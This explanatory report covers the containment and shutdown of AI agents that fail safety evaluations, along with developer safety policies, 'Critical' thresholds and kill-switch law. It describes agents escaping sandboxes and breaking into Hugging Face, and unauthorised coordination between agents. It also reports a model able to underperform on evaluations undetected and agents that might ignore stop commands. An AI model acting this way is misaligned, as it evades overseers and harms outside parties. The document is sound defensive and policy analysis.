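# Containment and shutdown of AI agents that fail safety evaluations

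## What it means to fail a safety evaluation, and what can be done to the agent

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending payments, with little human input at each step. Developers and users run safety evaluations on agents, before or after release, to test what a model can do or how it behaves in a structured way. When an agent fails an evaluation, someone has to decide what happens to it. Containment is any measure that limits what the agent can reach or do, from narrower permissions to full isolation. Shutdown ends the agent's processes and access, or ends all use of the model.

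The decision means choosing a response, setting its trigger level (the measured value or event that calls for it), and weighing how much it would disrupt the live system in which the agent works. Pausing an agent that drafts emails for an afternoon does little harm, but stopping one that routes a bank's payments may itself do damage. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud business, advises firms to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

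### What there is to stop

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber-defence agency (CISA). It defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and often runs on another company's servers. Credentials such as passwords and access keys let the agent act inside other systems. Many agents also have a memory that carries notes from one session to the next, and nearly all have a network connection.

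"Stopping the agent" can mean ending its process, cutting its link to the model, removing a tool, withdrawing its keys, wiping its memory or closing its network connection, and these have different effects. If an operator ends the process but leaves the keys valid, any program the agent launched can go on using them. If the operator closes the network, the process keeps running on whatever it can still reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts every key and logged-in session as part of an agent's "blast radius" and wants operators to be able to cut both network access and the connection to the model. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop similarly thought that isolating one machine may not be enough when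 the agent has many connected services, so containment should follow its permissions.

Credentials also make a misbehaving agent hard to detect. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent that pays a supplier twice uses a genuine login, and security software registers an authorised user on an authorised task. An executive of the security firm Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US guidance lists the model, its software, the host machine and the network as layers to monitor, but omits identity. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this criticism, but it is fair for agents that work through other firms' systems.

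### Capability findings and conduct failures

A capability finding is an evaluation result showing that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it tends to. OpenAI judged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its forthcoming Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". It responded by requiring monitoring of their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, whenever they run with tools. This requirement applies to every Astra-class model, however well it has behaved.

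A conduct failure is an evaluation or monitoring result showing that an agent did something outside its permissions, even if the act took no special skill. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place orders. If it places one, it has failed. Some tests measure conduct directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes recordings of agents at work, inserts an instruction to shut down, and measures whether the agent complies. The agent can verify who sent the instruction, because otherwise a refusal might reflect only reasonable doubt about its source.

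The nearest official term to "conduct failure" is the US agencies' "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), which covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. It excludes actions that an attacker induced, for instance by hiding commands in a document the agent reads. Conduct failure is broader and includes them. The cause matters for the later investigation but matters little in the first ten minutes, because the payments are going out whether or not an attacker induced them.

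An evaluation can find a capability or a conduct failure, and the two call for different responses. A capability is in the model's weights, so every copy of the model has it, and there may be no misbehaving process to halt. The useful measures are to control who may use the model and with which tools, monitor that use, and guard the weights. A conduct failure is an event at a particular time, involving a running process and the credentials it holds, and it may have harmed someone. The first job is to keep it from spreading.

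Conduct also depends heavily on the set-up around the model. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during that kind of test. It found that the rate of compromise can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. An operator may therefore be able to respond to a conduct failure by fixing the set-up instead of withdrawing the model. For the same reason, a clean record under one set-up is weak evidence of how the model will behave under another.

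Both kinds of result can arise in training, in tests before release and in live use. Agents already use tools during training, and OpenAI traced the first unauthorised messages between its agents to a training run in May 2026. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains that in tests before release, evaluators may relax some safeguards to see behaviour that those safeguards would suppress. They may let an expected failure continue, provided that an outer barrier holds, and stop only when the failure threatens that barrier or reaches an agreed limit. In live use, the operator instead blocks or contains unsafe activity at once, while trying not to interrupt legitimate work. The same alert can therefore justify closer monitoring in a laboratory but an immediate stop in a payments department.

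Most publicly recorded incidents come from the laboratory. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists incidents that include ten from evaluations in 2026 and one from an internal test. Of those eleven, it marks one as ending in a safe stop, seven as not, and three as unknown. AI developers have published accounts of their own failures, and businesses that only use agents have less reason to, so the high share of laboratory incidents is probably weak evidence of where agents fail most.

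### The responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and alert | Nothing | Everything | Nothing to undo |
| Block one action | A single tool call or transaction | The agent, which may try another route | Yes |
| Require human approval | Chosen actions, until a person agrees | Every action outside the rule | Yes |
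| Lower limits on volume or value | Activity above the limit | Harmful actions small enough to fit under it | Yes |
| Remove tools | A whole class of action | The agent, with its other tools | Yes |
| Revoke credentials | New access with those keys, by any program | The process, and any keys the operator missed | Only by issuing new keys |
| Move to a sandbox | Contact with outside systems, if the walls hold | Work inside the sandbox | Yes |
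| Revert to an older version | Faults that came with the newer version | The service, often with the same memory and permissions | Yes |
| Suspend | All new steps by the agent | Work it has delegated or scheduled | Yes, since state and records survive |
| Shut down | The agent's processes and access | Activity outside the operator's control | By a restart, with possible loss of unsaved work |
| Lock away the weights | All use of the developer's own copies | Copies that others hold | Yes, unless the developer deletes them |

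The order is approximate. For an agent that only pays invoices, revoking its one banking credential stops as much work as suspending the agent.

At the start of 2026, many firms still relied on the measures near the top of the table. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 11% said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job, PYMNTS reports. Another 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% only log it. The survey predates the summer's widely reported incidents, and practice may have changed since.

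Restriction keeps the agent running with fewer permissions, tools, users or transactions. It includes requiring human approval, lowering limits and removing tools. TechTarget recommends limits on spending and request rates, which catch runaway loops well but don't stop a single wrong payment of ordinary size. Removing the payment tool prevents such a payment, and a firm can often do this in advance because, as Gulf News observes, an agent allowed to review invoices need not be allowed to release money.

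A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. Its weak points are the services the agent can still reach. OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents access to an internal service for installing software, and the agents used it to reach the internet. The US agencies tell organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit such gaps.

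Reverting to an older version keeps the service running, but it helps only if the fault lies in the newer version. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) lists an immediate switch to another model among its measures, and more broadly advises acting on the smallest possible unit, such as one module or one outside connection. Operators who cannot see which part has failed tend to switch off the whole system, so better records of what an agent is doing also let them shut down less of it.

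Suspension is a temporary stop with the agent's state and records kept. TechTarget describes a version that freezes one session or one queue of transactions and leaves the rest of the agent working. Shutdown usually needs a kill switch, a prepared mechanism for stopping a system immediately. The security company CrowdStrike sells one that ends the agent's process, prevents a relaunch and cuts its access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. TechTarget advises keeping the switch outside the agent's own reasoning because an agent that can ignore a stop command will ignore it. The advice is sound, since operators should not have to find out during an emergency whether an agent will comply, but TechTarget's reason is too strong. *ShutdownMod* treats compliance as something that can differ between models and needs measuring.

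Developers rarely lock away a model's weights, but OpenAI did so in 2026 with the research model chiefly responsible for the July intrusion. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that under the US guidance, organisations should preserve weights as evidence, which gives developers a reason to lock them away rather than destroy them. Locking weights away has no effect on copies that other people run.

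*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) extends the ladder of responses to cutting off national networks and electricity supplies, for catastrophes far beyond what any single business could handle. Its distinction between accidental failures and systems that work against their operators is also useful for less severe incidents. Accidental failures suit automatic stops with a quick reset, like the circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move past a set limit. A system that works against its operators calls for deliberate, authorised steps that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. However, an operator may not know at first which case applies.

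### What a stop does not reach

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo those it has already taken. If the agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping it may not cancel the instruction, according to Gulf News, and the business must find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The payment may already be final, in which case the sender can no longer revoke it. Sent emails and deleted records pose the same problem. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* therefore lists reversibility as one of three factors that determine how strong the controls need to be, along with the stakes and the range of actions the agent can take. Irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

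Work inside the operator's own systems can also continue after the agent stops. The agent may have passed a task to another agent, scheduled one for midnight or launched a program that runs independently. Lu describes a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so shutting down the agent triggers new activity. To prevent this, the operator must disable the task before stopping the agent. That requires a record of everything the agent has started, and the record must be protected from the agent. The shutdown controller uses it to cancel tasks and withdraw permissions, and a separate program then checks that nothing is still running. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well. In an emergency, the operator stops the agent before doing these checks.

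### Errors, stand-ins and restarts

A false alarm is a trigger that fires when nothing unsafe is happening. The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 agent sessions that its detector had flagged. Its *Beyond the Prompt* reports that 561 were authorised work and 21 were confirmed detections. If every flag had suspended its session, the company would have interrupted more than 26 legitimate sessions for every confirmed detection. These are one firm's internal figures for a detector designed mainly to detect people misusing agents, and other monitors may do better or worse.

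A person can miss a failure as easily as a program can. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About two weeks later, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews, speaking of kill switches, that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". OpenAI has since changed its policy so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

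The harm from a false alarm depends largely on the fallback, meaning the person, older model or simpler program that takes over when an agent stops. Under Lu's rule, if a service must continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. This is easy to arrange for a planned suspension but much harder for an automatic stop that fires within a second, unless the replacement is already standing by.

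The restart condition is what the operator must show before a stopped agent may run again. National Law Review's account of the US guidance describes a demanding version, in which the operator rebuilds the agent from verified copies of the model and software, tests that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and replays the original incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. Lu adds a review of any saved memory that the agent will reuse, since an old instruction there could restart the same behaviour. Somebody must also have the authority to approve the restart. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to settle who can stop an agent before they deploy it, and considers an agent that they cannot contain "not ready for deployment".

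## What AI developers' own policies say must follow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy setting out in advance what the company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. The policies began as voluntary commitments, but some laws now require large developers to have one. They deal almost entirely with capability findings. In each policy, the developer promises to take certain measures once a model reaches a specified level of ability. Rules for conduct failures came later, mostly after the incidents of summer 2026, and OpenAI announced its rules in posts and reports separate from its policy.

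### Triggers, decisions and actions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no person involved. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

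When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI writes that standard itself and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so the condition for resuming development is easier to meet than it sounds. In the 2025 text, OpenAI listed security controls only for High models and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

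The chief executive, who runs the business that a halt would delay, makes the final decision or designates someone else to make it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can act without it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* starts from levels of model ability, such as being able to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with "basic technical backgrounds". The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's protections are adequate, and Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. The company no longer promises to stop on its own if the protections fall short.

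Google DeepMind calls its triggers "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the cyber level if its help with major attacks is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Tests have alert thresholds below that level. When a model crosses one, the company draws up a response plan, which may include pausing deployment or development. Before a general release, a governance body must accept a safety case, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

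| Policy | Example of a trigger | Who decides | Action due | Restart or release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Security controls in development, safeguards before release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or novel attacks from a general goal | As for High | Safeguards during development; a halt if no Critical standard exists | OpenAI has specified the standard, and its safeguards are sufficient |
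| Anthropic | Significant weapons help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Protections against misuse and theft; public risk reports | No fixed condition, since no halt is automatic |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber help causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Company governance bodies | A response plan, which may include a hold | An accepted safety case |

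### How the companies chose the levels

For each kind of ability, OpenAI's staff describe how a model could contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They then identify what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm meaningfully more likely. The process covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Staff make these decisions mostly by expert judgement.

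OpenAI runs automated evaluations and sets "indicative thresholds" for them beforehand, meaning scores at which a model may have reached a level. A high score is a warning but does not decide the matter by itself, because the advisory group also weighs how sound the test was and may ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a laboratory study. Under the framework, the final determination reflects "holistic judgment".

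The framework's most nearly numerical trigger concerns self-improvement. A model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it. The cyber trigger has no numbers, and experts can reasonably disagree about what "many", "hardened" and "all severity levels" mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argued early on that the High level for cyber was vague, that the Critical level was extremely high, and that it was unclear how much assurance the misuse safeguards had to provide.

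A developer can allow for error by acting before it is sure that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* used the same logic, stating that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model then in development. A rule that applies when danger cannot be ruled out takes effect earlier than one that requires proof of danger, and it applies more often as tests become harder to interpret.

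OpenAI adds another margin by making its tests harsh. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools and software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Earlier versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies added a margin through the timing of tests. Anthropic planned to retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase, so that a model could not become much more capable between tests.

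These margins depend on the model trying its best. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring. For such cases, the framework prescribes a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Astra still scored high enough to cross the Critical level, so the weakness did no harm in this instance. It would matter more for a model that scores just below a threshold.

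In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could monitor and understand models well enough. He did not suggest a figure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains that models make from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. OpenAI has published a series of perplexity values, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Unlike the cyber trigger, perplexity gives a definite number, but that number is only indirectly related to any particular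 harm.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about a dozen large technology and security companies and about forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

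Limiting who may use a model is a sensible response to a capability finding, but Anthropic's policy did not require it. The company stated in the model's system card, which describes the model and its tests, that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The best-known restriction of a model that spring is therefore poor evidence that written triggers work, although it suggests that a developer may hold back a valuable product when the danger is plain to its own staff. Outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they cannot use the policy to insist on the same treatment for the next model.

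### The dispute over "Critical"

OpenAI's framework came into question in July 2026, after the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that several specialists thought the models had reached the Critical cyber level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this but promised a technical report.

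Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also read the text as covering the incident, but he saw that OpenAI could object that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require more serious exploits than the agents had used, such as ones that give control of a computer's operating system at its deepest level. This is a fair defence against the condition about zero-days, which also requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but not against the condition about novel attacks on hardened targets, which contains neither phrase. OpenAI wrote in its later technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The company could still reply that what a group of agents did by sharing notes across many test runs and using passwords that people had left in public is different from what one model can do. On balance, the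 critics had the better reading of the novel-attack condition, but the text does not settle the question.

OpenAI answered indirectly, in two posts. On 7 August it said it had assessed earlier models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", at High. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but an unreleased research model did most of it, and OpenAI did not name that model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which implies that OpenAI had not put the research model at that level, but neither post explains why.

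OpenAI gave much fuller evidence for Astra. The model scored 100% on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and, in a separate exercise on a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user account to full control. This comes close to the kind of exploit Johnson thought the threshold might require.

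OpenAI's handling of Astra also showed what "halt further development" meant in practice. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused only the internal Astra work that fell short of new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of workloads were still waiting and that the company's largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical, and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

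This is defensible under the framework, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and in August its new requirements for isolation, monitoring and network access in effect specified one. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue their work until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took. But OpenAI apparently wrote the standard while the model that needed it was already running, although it had said it would update the framework before reaching Critical with any model. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it applied the 2025 definition to Astra.

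OpenAI first released Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to more organisations doing defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged this would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. One reason OpenAI gave for judging the safeguards sufficient was that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework contains no figure to compare either percentage with.

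Fortune had reported a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said the company had skipped required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but does not attach that condition to the safeguard, which is in the next column of the table. OpenAI's interpretation is possible, but a reader who relied on the list of requirements would not have expected it.

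### Anthropic drops its promise to pause, then delays

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of ability. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause alone. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may become less safe. It added that tests of some models had neither established nor ruled out danger. It also thought that one company could not achieve the old policy's strongest security without government help. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

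Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected in TIME that danger could now rise by small steps with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold is useful because it forces a decision at a point that people might otherwise pass without making one. The grey zone Anthropic describes is a real difficulty for thresholds, but it could equally have been a reason to act earlier, as the company did with Claude Opus 4.

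The argument from competition also applies less well to break-ins by a company's own agents than to capability findings. A rival may soon release a model with the same abilities whatever Anthropic does, but a pause prevents the company's agents from breaking into other people's systems even if every competitor carries on. OpenAI's framework has a similar but narrower clause about rivals. The company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than that developer.

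In practice Anthropic went on pausing things. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described halting cyber evaluations and risky training environments after several of its models had entered real computer systems without permission. It also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

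Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed training although no trigger required it. Its defenders can fairly say that the company did not need a binding rule to slow down. But the delay was optional, and customers and regulators cannot tell from the policy when the next one is due. Outsiders can easily check how many weeks a delay lasts, but that does not show them whether the safeguards have improved by the end.

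OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the same connection to competition on the day of Amodei's announcement. They argued for common standards so that companies that take more time on safety do not lose out to faster rivals. They did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Rules for conduct failures

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity by agents and let the evaluation run. None of the capability triggers would have helped them decide, because they needed to know who could stop the evaluation and how sure that person had to be, rather than how capable the model was. OpenAI had also given safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework, preferring continuous attack exercises against its own safeguards. Drills give staff practice at this kind of decision, though they might not have changed this one.

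The rules that followed cover misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In its technical report, OpenAI commits to severity thresholds for three responses: immediate containment, a fix while training continues, and a fix before the next run. The middle level is for bad habits a model may pick up, such as cheating on a task, that engineers can correct without stopping training. Behaviour that may call for escalation includes trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorisation, and defeating another company's security controls. OpenAI was still deciding which behaviour belonged at which level when it published the report.

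OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts is more definite. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. If a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research teams at any hour. Once paged, they have 30 minutes to either "conclusively determine" that the alarm is false or pause the activity. In June, responders could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas this rule requires them to justify letting a run continue.

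Anthropic's experience supports the stricter test. The company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Two consecutive half-hours give an agent a long time to act. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents took 29 minutes to go from uploading a rigged file to posting Hugging Face's credentials where other agents could use them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, so an hour-long response would still have been fast enough. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, after improving its detection of exactly this kind of behaviour.

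The rule also depends on someone responding when paged. OpenAI's report describes infrastructure, then in development, that would automatically terminate an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short period. The company's training guidelines of 29 September went further and recommended a system that alerts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. By November, work stopped automatically if monitors detected that a model in training had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

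凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes Control Room, the central system behind these stops. A monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job asks the model for output, the servers check its permission and refuse. This can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached briefly. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it governs until it is working again. In a research laboratory, a mistaken halt of this kind wastes time and computing power, which OpenAI evidently considers acceptable.

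For its internal cyber evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into permitted and suspect, to detect attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and only then alerts a person. A false alarm wastes one test run, so there is little reason to wait for a person to review the action first.

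OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. It first applied the 30-minute rule to training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, then extended it to all internal use of Astra with tools.

The monitor can also interrupt tasks run by Astra's paying customers. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the paused action and continue, but if a business reaches the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. A firm that builds an agent on such a model therefore has a second kill switch in its system, controlled by the model's developer. The firm needs a fallback for stops that it did not order and may not be able to predict.

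Restart conditions for conduct failures are less settled than the triggers. OpenAI planned to specify who may pause or isolate a system and who may approve its restoration. After the July incident, it reviewed research workloads one at a time before letting them resume. Anthropic has used a more formal test in training. During a freeze of about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems and reinstated each one only after staff had fixed it.

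### What outsiders can check

A published policy is useful because it records what a company committed to do, in what words, and when. Calvin and Johnson could challenge OpenAI in July because they could quote the word "halt" from its policy, and anyone can compare Anthropic's 2026 policy with earlier versions. OpenAI also promises to disclose its test results and its reasoning for major releases, which critics can then compare with its policy.

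A policy is not proof that the company followed it. The developer designs the tests, holds most of the results, decides what "sufficiently" means and can amend the policy. OpenAI reviews its own at least once a year. A slower release also doesn't prove that the policy caused the delay. OpenAI attributed its slowdown in August to both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. Without the break-in, the framework alone might have led to a shorter pause or none.

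Evidence of compliance has to come from people with access to the systems and some independence from the developer. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models behaved in the July incident, with a separate report to follow. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI chose the assessors, but they can look at records that readers of the framework cannot see, including those that show whether somebody paused the run when the half-hour was up.

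## What laws, bills and official guidance require

A developer can amend its own safety policy, so outsiders can enforce a duty to stop a dangerous system only if the law imposes that duty. In early December 2026, there was little such law. The European Union had the most, the United States and the United Kingdom were still debating bills, and the most practical advice on stopping agents came from voluntary guidance.

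### Law in force

The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system is high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. If a business using such a system has reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

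These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The duties will still not cover most agents in finance, because the list includes scoring a person's credit but not routing payments or trading securities.

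The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This procedure is suitable for deciding whether a model should stay on the market, but it is too slow to contain an agent that is already running on someone else's servers.

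The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes what providers should do when they find a model's risks unacceptable. The code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and develop, release or use the model only if it is. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, or add safeguards, and then assess the risk again. Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, as it does under the policies that developers publish themselves, but under the code a regulator can ask to see the reasoning.

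The United States has no federal statute written for stopping AI models. When the Commerce Department wanted two Anthropic models shut down in June 2026, it had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to Ted Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Some states have gone further than Congress, though mostly on disclosure. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it does not require them to shut down models.

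California also has a 2026 executive order on emergency shutoffs. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Oregon's governor ordered officials on 23 September to develop safeguards for AI the state buys, including "consideration" of a kill switch for certain systems. Governors' orders generally direct state agencies, so they affect private developers mainly through what a state is willing to buy.

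### The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January, when new members arrive and unfinished bills lapse.

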